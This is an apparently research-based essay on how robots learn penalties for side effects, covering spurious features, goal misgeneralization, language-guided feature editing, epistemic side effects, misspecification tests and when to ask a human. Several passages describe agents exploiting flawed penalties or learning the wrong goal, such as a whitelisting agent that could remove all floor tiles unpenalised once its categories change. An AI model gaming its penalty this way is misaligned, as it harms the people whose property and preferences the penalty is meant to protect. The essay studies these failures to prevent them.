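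*R-Align* (2026) reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing often pick the right answer for unsound reasons. On three benchmarks, the rate of this "spurious correctness" was between 37% and 62% for RRM-32B, and between 20% and 40% for Qwen3-14B. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, judged the reasoning, so the figures depend on its judgement. A model's written reasons may also differ from what determined its choice. Still, accuracy on comparisons is a poor guide to which features a reward model relies on, as Tien and colleagues had found with robots.

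### When harmful examples are rare

None of these experiments learned a penalty for side effects, and the results carry over only in part.

Penalties have one advantage over the spinning robot's reward, which increased with the robot's speed. A penalty that never falls below 0 can't reward a harmful act, so at worst it fails to discourage it. The designer has to enforce that lower limit because a learned penalty can be negative, as when a straight line fitted to brightness gave the drawings a penalty of −7.5.

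The rarity of harm works against them. Suppose people mind when something fragile breaks, and each object also has 100 irrelevant yes-or-no properties, such as being blue or standing in the shade. Each is present in half of all objects, independently of the rest. On average, the number of irrelevant properties that all k harmful examples happen to share is 100 × 0.5ᵏ:

| Harmful examples | Irrelevant properties they all share |
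|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.0001 |

With five harmful examples, about three rules of the form "fragile and blue" fit all the labels. Harmless examples can't eliminate these rules, because they only eliminate rules that are too broad. A stone isn't fragile, so "fragile" and "fragile and blue" both give it 0, and a thousand more stones wouldn't help distinguish them. When harmful examples are rare, the penalty's category therefore tends to be too narrow, which is the more dangerous error.

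A learner biased toward simple rules would still learn a rule based on fragility alone if fragility were one of its inputs. A network that takes camera images as input doesn't have that property directly, so a rule about colour may be simpler for it to learn.

Because harm is rare, accuracy, the usual test, is also nearly useless. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a penalty of 0 for everything is 99% accurate. Comparisons have a similar weakness, because most pairs of actions contain no harm and the human has no reason to prefer either. The task score drops when a robot spins instead of reaching for its target, but it may not drop when a robot breaks a bowl on the way and still finishes on time.

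### Varying the training scenes

The most direct remedy is to separate the features in training. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the goal the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When the target could appear anywhere in a small region in one corner, the agent still headed for the corner, and this changed only once the region was quite large.

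For the sweeping robot, the designer could put out vases of many colours. If each irrelevant property varies randomly and independently, ten harmful examples are usually enough to rule out all 100, as the table above shows. The designer doesn't need to know what the properties are, but must avoid holding any of them constant, which is difficult in practice. Someone who buys fifty vases of different colours from one shop may not notice that they all have a sticker on the base. Some properties can't be separated from fragility this way. For example, almost everything made of thin glass is fragile.

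Srivastava and colleagues use a similar method for text, which doesn't need a list of the spurious features either. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. The method also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. One may be longer or neater, but neither answers the question, so the reward model learns that length and neatness alone should not raise the score. The researchers report gains in average accuracy of up to 5.4% on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, and up to 13.2% in its safety category.

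Even with the ties, however, a flexible enough model could learn to ignore length when an answer is irrelevant and still reward it when the answer is relevant. The gains suggest that this mostly doesn't happen, but the labels don't rule it out. The method also depends on the language model's list of what matters.

Other researchers change the model instead of the data. Lu and colleagues train a second network to predict from an answer what the user asked for, and use its errors to steer the reward model towards answers that fit the question. That network picked out shorter and less sycophantic answers with 87.7% accuracy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into a part that should affect the score and a part, covering things like length and style, that should not. Both methods target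 known kinds of distraction in text, but it is less obvious which properties of an object like a garden ornament would count as "style".

A robot can also learn something from new scenes that nobody has labelled. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the right goal by continuing to learn, without reward information, on levels with relocated coins. Seeing a coin far from the end wall shows that reaching the coin and reaching the end wall are different goals, but the agent needs some other reason to prefer the coin.

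### Teaching the feature and explaining the objection

People can also teach the robot what "fragile" means before they teach it what to avoid. Tien and colleagues suggest learning high-level features such as "scratched" separately, and cite *feature expansive reward learning*, a method that Andreea Bobu and others proposed in 2021. For side effects, the main advantage is that nothing has to break while the robot learns the feature. Someone can sort 200 household objects into fragile and sturdy in an afternoon. With "fragile" as an input, the robot needs only a few examples of actual harm to learn that fragility matters. This addresses the shortage of harmful examples better than any other remedy here, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers programmed the extra input themselves in the scratching task.

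The robot learns the feature from examples, so if all the fragile objects in the afternoon's sorting were shiny, it may have learned "shiny" instead of "fragile". Someone also has to realise that the robot lacks the concept of fragility.

The person who objects often knows why, but none of the feedback formats that Anand and Saisubramanian use conveys the reason. A yes-or-no answer can at best narrow the four candidate penalties for the vase to two, whereas "Careful, that would shatter" narrows them to one.

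*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method that learns from remarks of this kind. In its main example, a robot carries coffee over a laptop and the user tells it not to spill any. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) then edits the robot's list of features in three steps. First it adds the distance to the laptop, which was missing. Then it generalises that feature to all electronic devices, since the laptop was only one example of what the user was worried about. Finally it removes features it classifies as irrelevant, here the distance to a bowl. The robot learns the weights on the resulting features from demonstrations.

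The researchers tested FLEX on a 9-by-9 grid with different faults in the initial list. A score of 1 means the best possible route and 0 the worst:

| Fault in the list of features | Method that only adds | Method that only removes | One open-ended request to the language model | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| category too narrow | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
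| irrelevant feature | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| all three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The methods without a step for generalising did worst when a category was too narrow, and categories are likely to be too narrow when harm is rare. In a 12-person study, participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features, including on avoiding unintended consequences. They typed their own corrections, but the researchers told them which preference to convey.

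FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, and the paper acknowledges that this fails for personal or unusual preferences. Many side effects involve such preferences. A language model will infer that laptops are like phones, but not that a chipped bowl belonged to someone's grandmother. This makes the step that removes features dangerous, because it may remove the bowl's feature in response to a remark about a laptop. People's reasons are also incomplete. "That would shatter" explains why someone objects to breaking this vase, but not whether they would mind damage to a wild flower.

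### Letting language decide what is relevant

A robot can also use language to decide which inputs to ignore. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, worked with a robot arm that hands over a mug of coffee. Its state is a list of 19 numbers, which include the positions of the arm, a person, a laptop and a table. From an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model produces a mask m, with mⱼ = 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Training then adds the loss

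λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

where r is the learned reward. If changing the table's height moves the reward from 4 to 7, and the mask marks that height as irrelevant, the extra loss is 3λ. Changing the laptop's position costs nothing, because the mask marks it as relevant.

This method agreed with the true preferences up to 15% more often than one that used the instruction only as another input, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. On a real robot arm, with masks from the language model, the gap between its choices and the best available movement was 44.8% smaller on average. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero did poorly with the same masks, because a mistake in a mask then permanently removes useful information.

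With clear instructions, the masks included every relevant number, along with some irrelevant ones. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", they left out 9% of the relevant numbers. First comparing the instruction with the demonstration helped exclude irrelevant numbers, but the masks still left out about 12% of the relevant ones.

For side effects, a correct mask can be worse than a mistaken one. If the instruction is about the laptop, the loss trains the reward to ignore the vase on the table. The features that Merker and colleagues' robot sorts as irrelevant carry the same risk. It would be safer to mask only properties that someone has explicitly ruled out, such as colour, and to leave objects unmasked even if nobody has mentioned them.

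### When the robot's categories change

Even a penalty on the right feature depends on how the agent divides the world into objects, and this may change after people have finished teaching it. TurnTrout gives the example of a whitelisting agent that counts breaking up a tiled floor as a side effect. At first the agent represents the floor as one object, so prying up a tile turns an object of the class "floor" into something else and incurs a penalty. Later it comes to represent the floor as, say, 400 separate objects of the class "tile". A pried-up tile is still a tile, so no object changes class, and the agent could remove all 400 without penalty.

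People's preferences and the whitelist are unchanged. TurnTrout's method assumes that the agent's categories stay fixed and that it doesn't need to recognise objects at several levels at once, such as a forest, a tree and the tree's bark. The floor example casts doubt on both assumptions. An agent that kept "floor" as an object alongside the tiles would still detect the damage, but someone would have to decide which larger objects to track.

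FLEX makes such changes deliberately, since its generalising step replaces the code for an existing feature. Retraining a network can make them without anyone noticing. TurnTrout first thought that the old and new categories should give the same scores to the same worlds, but he considers this hard to prove even for someone who knows how the categories correspond. A more practical, though partial, check is for the designer to store recordings of past actions, run the old and new versions of the penalty on them, and have a person look at every large difference. This would catch the missing floor if one of the recordings shows somebody lifting a tile.

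## Side effects on things the agent does not perceive

The agent that lost track of the floor still had tiles in its model. In other cases, nothing in the model corresponds to the harm, so choosing more carefully among the model's features won't help.

Sometimes the agent's sensors miss the relevant state, such as the data on the hard drive in TurnTrout's magnet example. In other cases the sensors register the state but the model discards it. The box-pushing robot's camera may show the rug clearly, but its designer may leave the surface type out of the model because the robot can plan a short route without it. The effect can also appear later or elsewhere, as when a robot leaves the fridge open and the food spoils after it has gone. Restoring a discarded input may take an hour of programming, but detecting the data on a drive would require a different instrument, and anticipating the spoiled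 food requires a model that predicts it.

However, a robot may be able to avoid a side effect without perceiving it. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as harmful. For example, a robot may see the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. If a person judges which effects are harmful, the robot may only need to observe the conditions that lead to them. The box-pushing robot needn't detect dirt in the fibres if it can tell that it is on a rug. Similarly, a robot could learn to keep magnets away from computers without being able to read a drive.

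### Why the feedback contradicts itself

Without the surface type, truthful answers about pushing the box seem to contradict each other, and a least-squares fit averages them. If pushing carries a penalty of 10 on 30% of surfaces and none on the rest, the average is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

Every push now has a penalty of 3, so the model doesn't prefer any surface to another. It even makes the robot's choice of route slightly worse. Two of the routes compared earlier show how:

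| Route | Moves | True penalty | True total | Learned penalty | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| over the rug | 8 | 20 | 28 | 24 | 32 |
| bare floor | 14 | 0 | 14 | 42 | 56 |

The learned penalty grows with the number of pushes, which gives the robot another reason to take the short route and ruin the rug. A classifier like the one Anand and Saisubramanian use would instead fail by predicting "no harm" for every push, because that is the most common answer.

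Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty when one state in the model corresponds to several real states whose side effects differ in severity. This works for some decisions. If carrying the box were 2 units per move worse for the robot's task than pushing it, a robot using an average penalty of 3 for pushing would correctly choose to carry. But the average depends on the mix of surfaces. In a house where 80% of the floor is rug, pushing does 8 units of harm per move on average, and the robot still expects only 3.

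Measuring uncertainty about the penalty doesn't reveal the problem. The answers have a standard deviation of about 4.6, so the average of n answers has a standard error of 4.6/√n, which is 0.46 after 100 answers and 0.046 after 10,000. A Bayesian robot becomes almost certain that the penalty for pushing is 3, and the networks in an ensemble all predict 3. Planning for the worst case doesn't help either, because the short route still has the fewest pushes if the robot assumes a penalty of 10 for each one.

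More data does not reduce the spread of the answers, but the spread can indicate that the model lacks a feature. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' framework, a harmful action causes the harm every time the agent takes it in the same state. If the judge is also consistent, different answers for the same input can have no other cause. In practice, answers can also differ because people make mistakes, members of a household disagree, and some harms happen only occasionally. A designer can check for carelessness by asking the same person about the same cell twice. If the answers match within each cell but differ between cells that give the model the same input, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

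This check works only if the missing feature varied while people taught the robot. If all the floorboards they judged were dry, their answers agree, so the robot has no warning that freshly varnished boards are different.

### Removing the features that matter

Saisubramanian and colleagues withheld features from the penalty models in both of their simulated tasks. They gave the box-pushing robot's model only b, the variable for whether it is pushing the box, and the car's model only the speed, without the puddles or pedestrians. They report that both agents learned less well and were less able to avoid harm, whereas with all the features, 500 queries were enough to reduce the harm sharply. The problem remained when the agents explored in a simulator instead of asking people, because the simulator's penalties conflict in the same way.

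The car has one advantage over the box-pushing robot, because driving slowly never splashes anyone. Suppose its route has 20 cells, four of them with puddles, and each slow move uses 1 unit of slack. A car that perceives puddles can avoid all splashing with a slack of 4. A car that has learned only that speed is harmful needs a slack of 20, because it must drive slowly everywhere. With a slack of 4, it slows down in four cells without knowing where the puddles are, so on average it speeds through 3.2 of the four puddles. Failing to perceive puddles therefore causes needless delay when the slack is large and harm when it is small.

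The box-pushing robot does have its own coordinates, so a designer could add them as an input to the penalty model. The robot could then learn that column 3, row 5 is a bad place to push a box. But it would need answers about many cells, and those answers would be useless in another room or after someone moved the rug.

### Planning models that cannot express the harm

The same difficulty affects planners that don't learn penalties. *Symbolic planners* describe the world with a list of facts that actions can make true or false, such as "the vase is intact". When people build such a model by hand, they usually write the goal at the same time, so the two fit together. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* explains how this changes when a program learns the model from data.

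The learned model may have no fact for whether the vase is intact. A user who foresees the danger then can't directly make the vase's survival part of the goal. Alternatively, the model may contain the fact but wrongly predict that a collision leaves the vase intact. The user then sees no need to mention the vase, and mentioning it wouldn't necessarily help, because the planner would still use the wrong prediction.

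In an example from the paper, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The model represents which cells are oily and how oil affects the animals, so the planner can have the truck clean up a few cells. If the model lacked those facts, driving straight to the factory would appear to change only the truck's position, and even a planner designed to change as few facts as possible would accept that plan.

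According to the paper, large, general-purpose models are more promising because they may represent many things their users wouldn't think to mention. It recommends learning more of an action's effects than just those relevant to one goal. This seems right, since a model scored only on predictions that matter for moving a truck can leave out the oil without lowering its score. But a large vocabulary only makes it possible to express the harm, and the planner still needs some reason to avoid oil in particular.

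Another option is to show the user several plans and let them choose. The user may know that one route passes a beaver's pond, even if the model doesn't represent ponds. But users can't always put in the effort this takes, and they have to recognize from the plan that it would cause harm.

### Effects that appear later or out of view

An agent that only compares what it sees before and after an action can miss side effects that happen out of view. TurnTrout asks how it is supposed to distinguish an object that has left the camera's view from one that has vanished. If the agent counts every disappearance as a change, it incurs a penalty for turning its camera away, but if it ignores disappearances, it incurs no penalty for what happens to objects it can't see. It could start a vase rolling towards the edge of a table, look away, and later find shards, which it would treat as a new object rather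 than as a change to the vase. To avoid this, the agent has to remember that the vase exists and predict what will happen to it while the camera is pointed elsewhere.

Delays also make feedback hard to use. A robot might leave the fridge open in the evening, and its owner might complain the next morning while it is vacuuming. If the robot links the complaint to what it is doing then, it learns that vacuuming is harmful. Saisubramanian and colleagues' learned penalty avoids this problem by covering only harm that immediately follows an action.

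Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, have the agent take into account how well others will be able to do once it has finished. When it reaches a final state s′, its reward is

α₁ × (reward for the last step) + γα₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

Each V is a guess about the next person's needs, and V(s′) is the total reward that person can expect starting from s′. P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own task and to others. In one simulated kitchen, an agent that considered only its own task took ingredients from the fridge and left it open. The remaining food spoiled, so the next agent couldn't make its salad. With the extra term, the agent avoided this.

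The agent doesn't have to watch the food spoil, because the value of the final state already includes the loss. But someone has to supply values that account for food spoiling in an open fridge, and the state has to include the fridge door. In most of these experiments, the agent was certain of the next agent's value function. A robot that had to learn these values from complaints would again have to connect the spoiled food to the open door.

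### Changing what people know

A robot can also do harm without damaging any object. If it tidies the kitchen and puts the knives in a different drawer, their owner no longer knows where they are. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an *epistemic side effect* as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that wasn't explicitly part of the agent's objective. Such effects can leave people with false beliefs or without knowledge they used to have. A true belief can also be unwelcome, as when someone learns about their own surprise party.

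An agent can't directly observe what people believe, so side effects on beliefs may be harder to avoid than physical ones. Klassen and colleagues adapt the method from the fridge example by replacing V(s′) with V(h, s′), where h is what the person has observed so far. The person's choices depend on h, but the results of those choices depend on the actual state s′. For example, someone who expects plates in the right-hand cupboard will look there first, even if the robot has moved them to the corner cupboard.

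In the experiments, a simulated robot cooks a meal and a person then uses the kitchen. The utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The person can't watch the robot or see into closed cupboards. Each action costs 1, and injury or illness costs more. The table shows how much reward the person lost because of what the robot did:

| Situation | Robot that ignores the person | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that considers what the person has seen |
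|---|---|---|---|
| person wants dishes and checks both cupboards if necessary | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| person wants utensils and checks both cupboards if necessary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| person wants dishes but checks only one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The robot that ignored the person put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. The robot that assumed the person could see everything chose the right-hand cupboard, where things were easier to reach. Only the third robot put each item back where the person expected it. In the wet-floor situation, the first two robots knocked over the warning sign, and the person slipped. In the last situation, they left a cupboard open, and the person saw the food, didn't know it had expired, ate it and fell ill.

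The result depends on how much weight the robot gives to the person's reward. The robot gets 4 less reward if it returns the items than if it leaves them all in the corner cupboard. Leaving them there lowers the person's reward by 7 if they want dishes and by nothing if they want utensils, an average of 3.5. With equal weights, the robot would have no reason to put the items back. Klassen and colleagues gave the person's reward a weight of about 4, which made returning the items worthwhile.

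The experiments show that a planner can avoid some epistemic side effects if it has a good model of the person. The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand, and the robot could see the whole kitchen. The method penalises a false belief only if it lowers the person's reward. Klassen and colleagues suggest representing beliefs explicitly, which could give a robot a reason to avoid misleading people even when this causes no practical loss.

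Learning such a penalty from feedback would be harder still, because people can't object to a false belief while they still hold it. If the robot asks about its work before they open the drawer, they will probably approve.

### Detecting feedback that nothing explains

Conflicting answers are one sign of a missing feature. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a more general test, which checks whether any of the robot's hypotheses explains what a person did. A hypothesis θ gives each movement x a cost C(x), and the robot assumes that people choose movements with probability

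P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C(x))

As in inverse reward design, a β of 0 means random choices and a large β means nearly perfect ones. Most methods fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with θ. A low estimate means the person's behaviour looks random under every hypothesis.

Suppose there are four possible movements, and each hypothesis assigns them the costs 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The person's choice costs 2 under "keep away from the laptop" and 3 under "keep close to the table":

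| β | Probability of the choice if the laptop matters | Probability of the choice if the table matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

With β fixed at 1, the choice is 2.7 times as probable under the laptop hypothesis as under the other, although the laptop hypothesis fits it poorly. After four such demonstrations, a robot that started out undecided between the two would be 98% sure that the person cares about the laptop. If the robot can also consider β = 0, which means the person acts at random, it finds that this explains the choice better than either hypothesis does at β = 1. At β = 0 the choice is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the robot doesn't draw a false conclusion about the laptop.

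Twelve people tested this by guiding a real robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were movement efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right hypothesis with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The robot had no feature for distance from the person, and when the participants tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was low for every hypothesis.

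The test failed when the participants started from a different position. Some of the movements that kept the coffee away from a person's body also kept it away from the laptop, and from these the robot assigned high confidence to the laptop, a spurious feature. Other demonstrations went straight past the laptop, and the robot's confidence was lower when it considered all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots consider more hypotheses, because one is then more likely to fit a given demonstration by accident. Only more varied demonstrations can then reveal the missing feature.

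The test also produces false alarms. In the laptop task, the most probable value of β was about 100 for a single good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together, because two of them came too close to the laptop. A low β can therefore mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that someone demonstrated the task poorly.

For physical corrections, the robot needs an estimate in real time. It compares the person's push u with u*, the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

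β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)]

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose someone twists the robot's hand to level a cup and also happens to lower it slightly. If the push had a strength of 5 and a push of 1 would have lowered the hand just as much, the difference of squares is 24. If the person had pushed almost straight down, so that the weakest equivalent push was 4.9, the difference would be about 1 and β about 24 times as high. The robot then learns less from the twist than from the push.

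In a study with 12 participants, this method significantly reduced errors when participants corrected something the robot had no feature for. It did no worse than the standard method when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning, but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding how they wanted it done. This makes sense, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the intended one, such as holding the cup upright.

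Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that detects feedback it cannot explain could stop and ask for clarification or, in some settings, ignore the correction and carry on. For side effects, ignoring the correction amounts to default-allow. For example, the robot continues to spill coffee after a person has objected. Stopping to ask is safer, but it still requires someone to notice the harm and react to it.

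### Predicting where the agent is blind

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) is about agents that learn in a simulator and then make mistakes in the real world because they lack the features to tell different states apart. The researchers use feedback from an *oracle*, a source of judgements about the agent's behaviour, to train a second model that predicts these blind spots, including in states without feedback. The labels are noisy and the two classes (blind spot or not) are unbalanced, so they combine supervised learning with methods for merging labels and calibrating the predicted probabilities. They also analyse how the type of feedback biases which blind spots the agent discovers.

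The second model can use only what the agent perceives. In the averaging example, it would predict a 30% chance of harm for every push. From this the robot can work out that it should call someone, but not which route to take. The prediction is more useful if the harm is related to something the robot can observe. If 60% of bedroom floor is rug but only 5% of hallway floor is, a robot that recognises rooms can go through the hallway even if it can't recognise rugs. However, the relationship may not hold in the next house, and whoever gives the feedback has to notice the difference that the robot misses.

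### Adding a feature or changing the room

Once the designer knows what is missing, they can add it. Restoring the surface type separates the average of 3 into 10 for the rug and 0 for bare floor. The designer can reuse the old answers only if the robot stored data from which a program can identify the surface, such as a camera image of each cell. Otherwise people have to answer the queries again.

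The designer also has to identify the cause. A homeowner can say that the rug is dirty without knowing that the robot's penalty model has no input for surface type. If the robot sent the cases with conflicting answers, preferably as pictures, the difference between them would be easier to find. Adding every available sensor reading would require less insight, but each reading is another possible spurious feature and requires more varied examples.

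*Environment shaping* avoids the need for the robot to learn anything. Someone rearranges the surroundings so that the robot's usual behaviour does less harm, for example by covering the rug. In the version by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the robot first shares some sample routes. The person estimates the harm and chooses the change with the highest value of

harm before − harm after − cost of the change

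The robot then plans again. If the change prevents it from finishing the task within its slack, the person undoes the change and tries another. The process stops when the harm is tolerable or no remaining change is worth making.

In the box-pushing test, pushing the box over the rug carries a penalty of 5 per cell. The test deducts 0.4 per cell of rug for removing it and 0.2 for covering it with a protective sheet. If the route crosses two cells of a 12-cell rug, the total penalty is 10. Removing the rug is then worth 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 and covering it is worth 10 − 2.4 = 7.6, so the person chooses the sheet.

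With at most five sample routes, this method found a change that prevented all the harm. Learning from feedback failed in the same test, partly because the robot's state didn't include the rug and partly because the robot had no slack for a detour. In a driving task with potholes, the person could fill the potholes or lower speed limits. Shaping prevented all the harm after ten sample routes if the person considered every possible change, but only reduced it if they considered four.

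It even helps that the rug isn't in the robot's state, because covering the rug then can't affect the robot's plans, and the person can rely on the route staying the same. Shaping can also prevent harm that no route avoids, for example when the rug covers the whole floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite studies in which people were generally willing to make small changes of this kind.

But the sheet protects only one rug, and a permanent change may get in the way of other tasks or other robots. The person also has to notice the harm and predict the robot's route well enough to choose a useful change. They don't need to know how the robot represents the room, so shaping is practical for homeowners who can't reprogram it. Someone can protect the data on a hard drive from a robot with a magnet by keeping a backup elsewhere, but only if they realise the data is at risk before the robot wipes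 the drive.

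## When to ask a human and when to act

A robot that reaches the drawings can cross them, go round them or ask somebody whether it may cross. In the earlier comparison of defaults, crossing did 10 units of harm if people minded, and the detour cost 2. Suppose that a question costs 0.5, for the person's attention and the robot's wait, and that the answer is always right. If p is the probability that people mind, the average costs are:

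| Choice | Average cost | p = 0.03 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross without asking | 10p | **0.3** | 2 | 9 |
| go round without asking | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| ask, then cross or go round | 0.5 + 2p | 0.56 | **0.9** | 2.3 |

The robot should cross if p, the probability that crossing does harm, is below q/(h − d), take the detour if p is above 1 − q/d, and ask a human if p is in between. Here h, d and q are the penalties for the harm, the detour and the question. If they are 10, 2 and 0.5, the robot should ask when p is between 0.0625 and 0.75. If q rises to 1.6, the two thresholds meet at p = 0.2, and for any larger q the robot should never ask. If h is 1,000 instead of 10, and q is still 0.5, the lower threshold falls to 0.0005, so the robot should ask even about things that are very probably harmless.

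An answer is worth more if the robot can reuse it. If the robot will meet ten sheets of drawings, it still loses 0.5 by asking once but loses 20 by going round them all, so asking is better than going round up to p = 0.975. The lower threshold stays at 0.0625 as long as somebody reports the first harm, because a robot that crosses without asking then also stops after one mistake.

Nobody knows p for a new object. A single decision depends only on the average of p, so a robot that thinks 0.01 and 0.5 equally likely should treat p as 0.255 and ask. But the labels for rugs and doormats don't determine that average. If the robot instead takes p from its learned penalty, it will ask least about the harms its model has missed. It will walk onto the wet varnish without asking, because all three networks in the earlier example rated that as harmless.

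### Asking about whatever is far from earlier answers

A robot can avoid estimating p by asking whenever its situation is unlike those it has already asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when this is enough. At each step t, their agent observes an input xₜ, a list of n numbers describing its situation. It then either takes an action yₜ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, where a catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The agent never observes these payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

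The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs over all T steps, which is the probability of finishing without a catastrophe. Most learning theory uses the sum, which can be high even when a catastrophe is likely. An agent with a 1% risk of catastrophe at each of 100 steps gets 99 of a possible 100 points, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The *regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach 0 as T grows.

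To use old answers in new situations, they assume *local generalisation*. If πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for some fixed number L

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Following the mentor's advice for a similar situation is nearly as safe as following their advice for the current one. With L = 2 and a distance of 0.01, using the advice for the similar situation adds at most 0.02 to the risk.

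This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help in the others. With 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 wrong moves. These small risks add up, and the agent's chance of finishing unharmed is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

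Real mentors are more predictable than this. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Take the rules of the form "go round every surface softer than some limit". None of them sends the robot over the softer of two surfaces and round the harder one, so the VC dimension is 1. The inputs must also not concentrate too heavily on a few points. (With a stricter condition on the class, a finite Littlestone dimension, they can arrive in any order, even one designed to mislead the agent.)

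The algorithm has two parts. The first, a version of a standard method called Hedge, keeps a weight for each candidate policy and follows a policy drawn at random according to these weights. At random times, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that gave the wrong answer. Before the agent acts, the second part finds the nearest stored question that the mentor answered with the action the agent is about to take. If that question is too far from the current situation, the agent asks the mentor.

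In the earlier example of distances, the floor was at (0, 0), the rug at (4, 3) and the drawings at (1, 6). Suppose the mentor has said to cross the floor and go round the rug. If the chosen policy would cross the drawings, the nearest object the mentor has said to cross is the floor, 6.1 away. If it would go round them, the nearest object the mentor has said to go round is the rug, 4.2 away. With a threshold of 1, the robot asks in both cases, without any estimate of p.

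Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the added risk from each one. With one-dimensional inputs and T = 1,000,000, the threshold is 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes and asks about 100,000 questions. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001L of risk, so the total added risk is at most about 0.01L. For a longer job, the designer sets a smaller threshold, which lowers the total added risk. The agent then asks more questions, but on a smaller share of steps.

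### Irreversible moves and many dimensions

A robot can easily avoid catastrophe if it does nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result on avoiding catastrophe to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the agent.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the need for a mentor with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can't find out which is which without risking permanent low reward. Many earlier guarantees compare the agent with a good policy only in the states the agent reached, so an agent stuck in Hell counts as successful because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead run the agent and the mentor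 separately from the same start and compare their total rewards.

They prove that if an algorithm keeps its total added risk of catastrophe below R in every environment that meets their assumptions, it falls short of the mentor's total reward by at most (T + 1)R. With their algorithm, both this shortfall and the number of questions grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and logarithms. The bound on the added risk of catastrophe is different and shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). That is also the number of questions divided by T, so one column can show both:

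| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Exponent | T^(−1/(2n+2)) for a million steps | Steps until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 50 | 101/102 | 87% | 10²⁰⁴ |

Each cell in Lavaland had 50 sensor readings. With that many dimensions, the robot could ask a human on most of its first million steps and still be within the theorem's limit. The theorem doesn't usefully limit the risk either.

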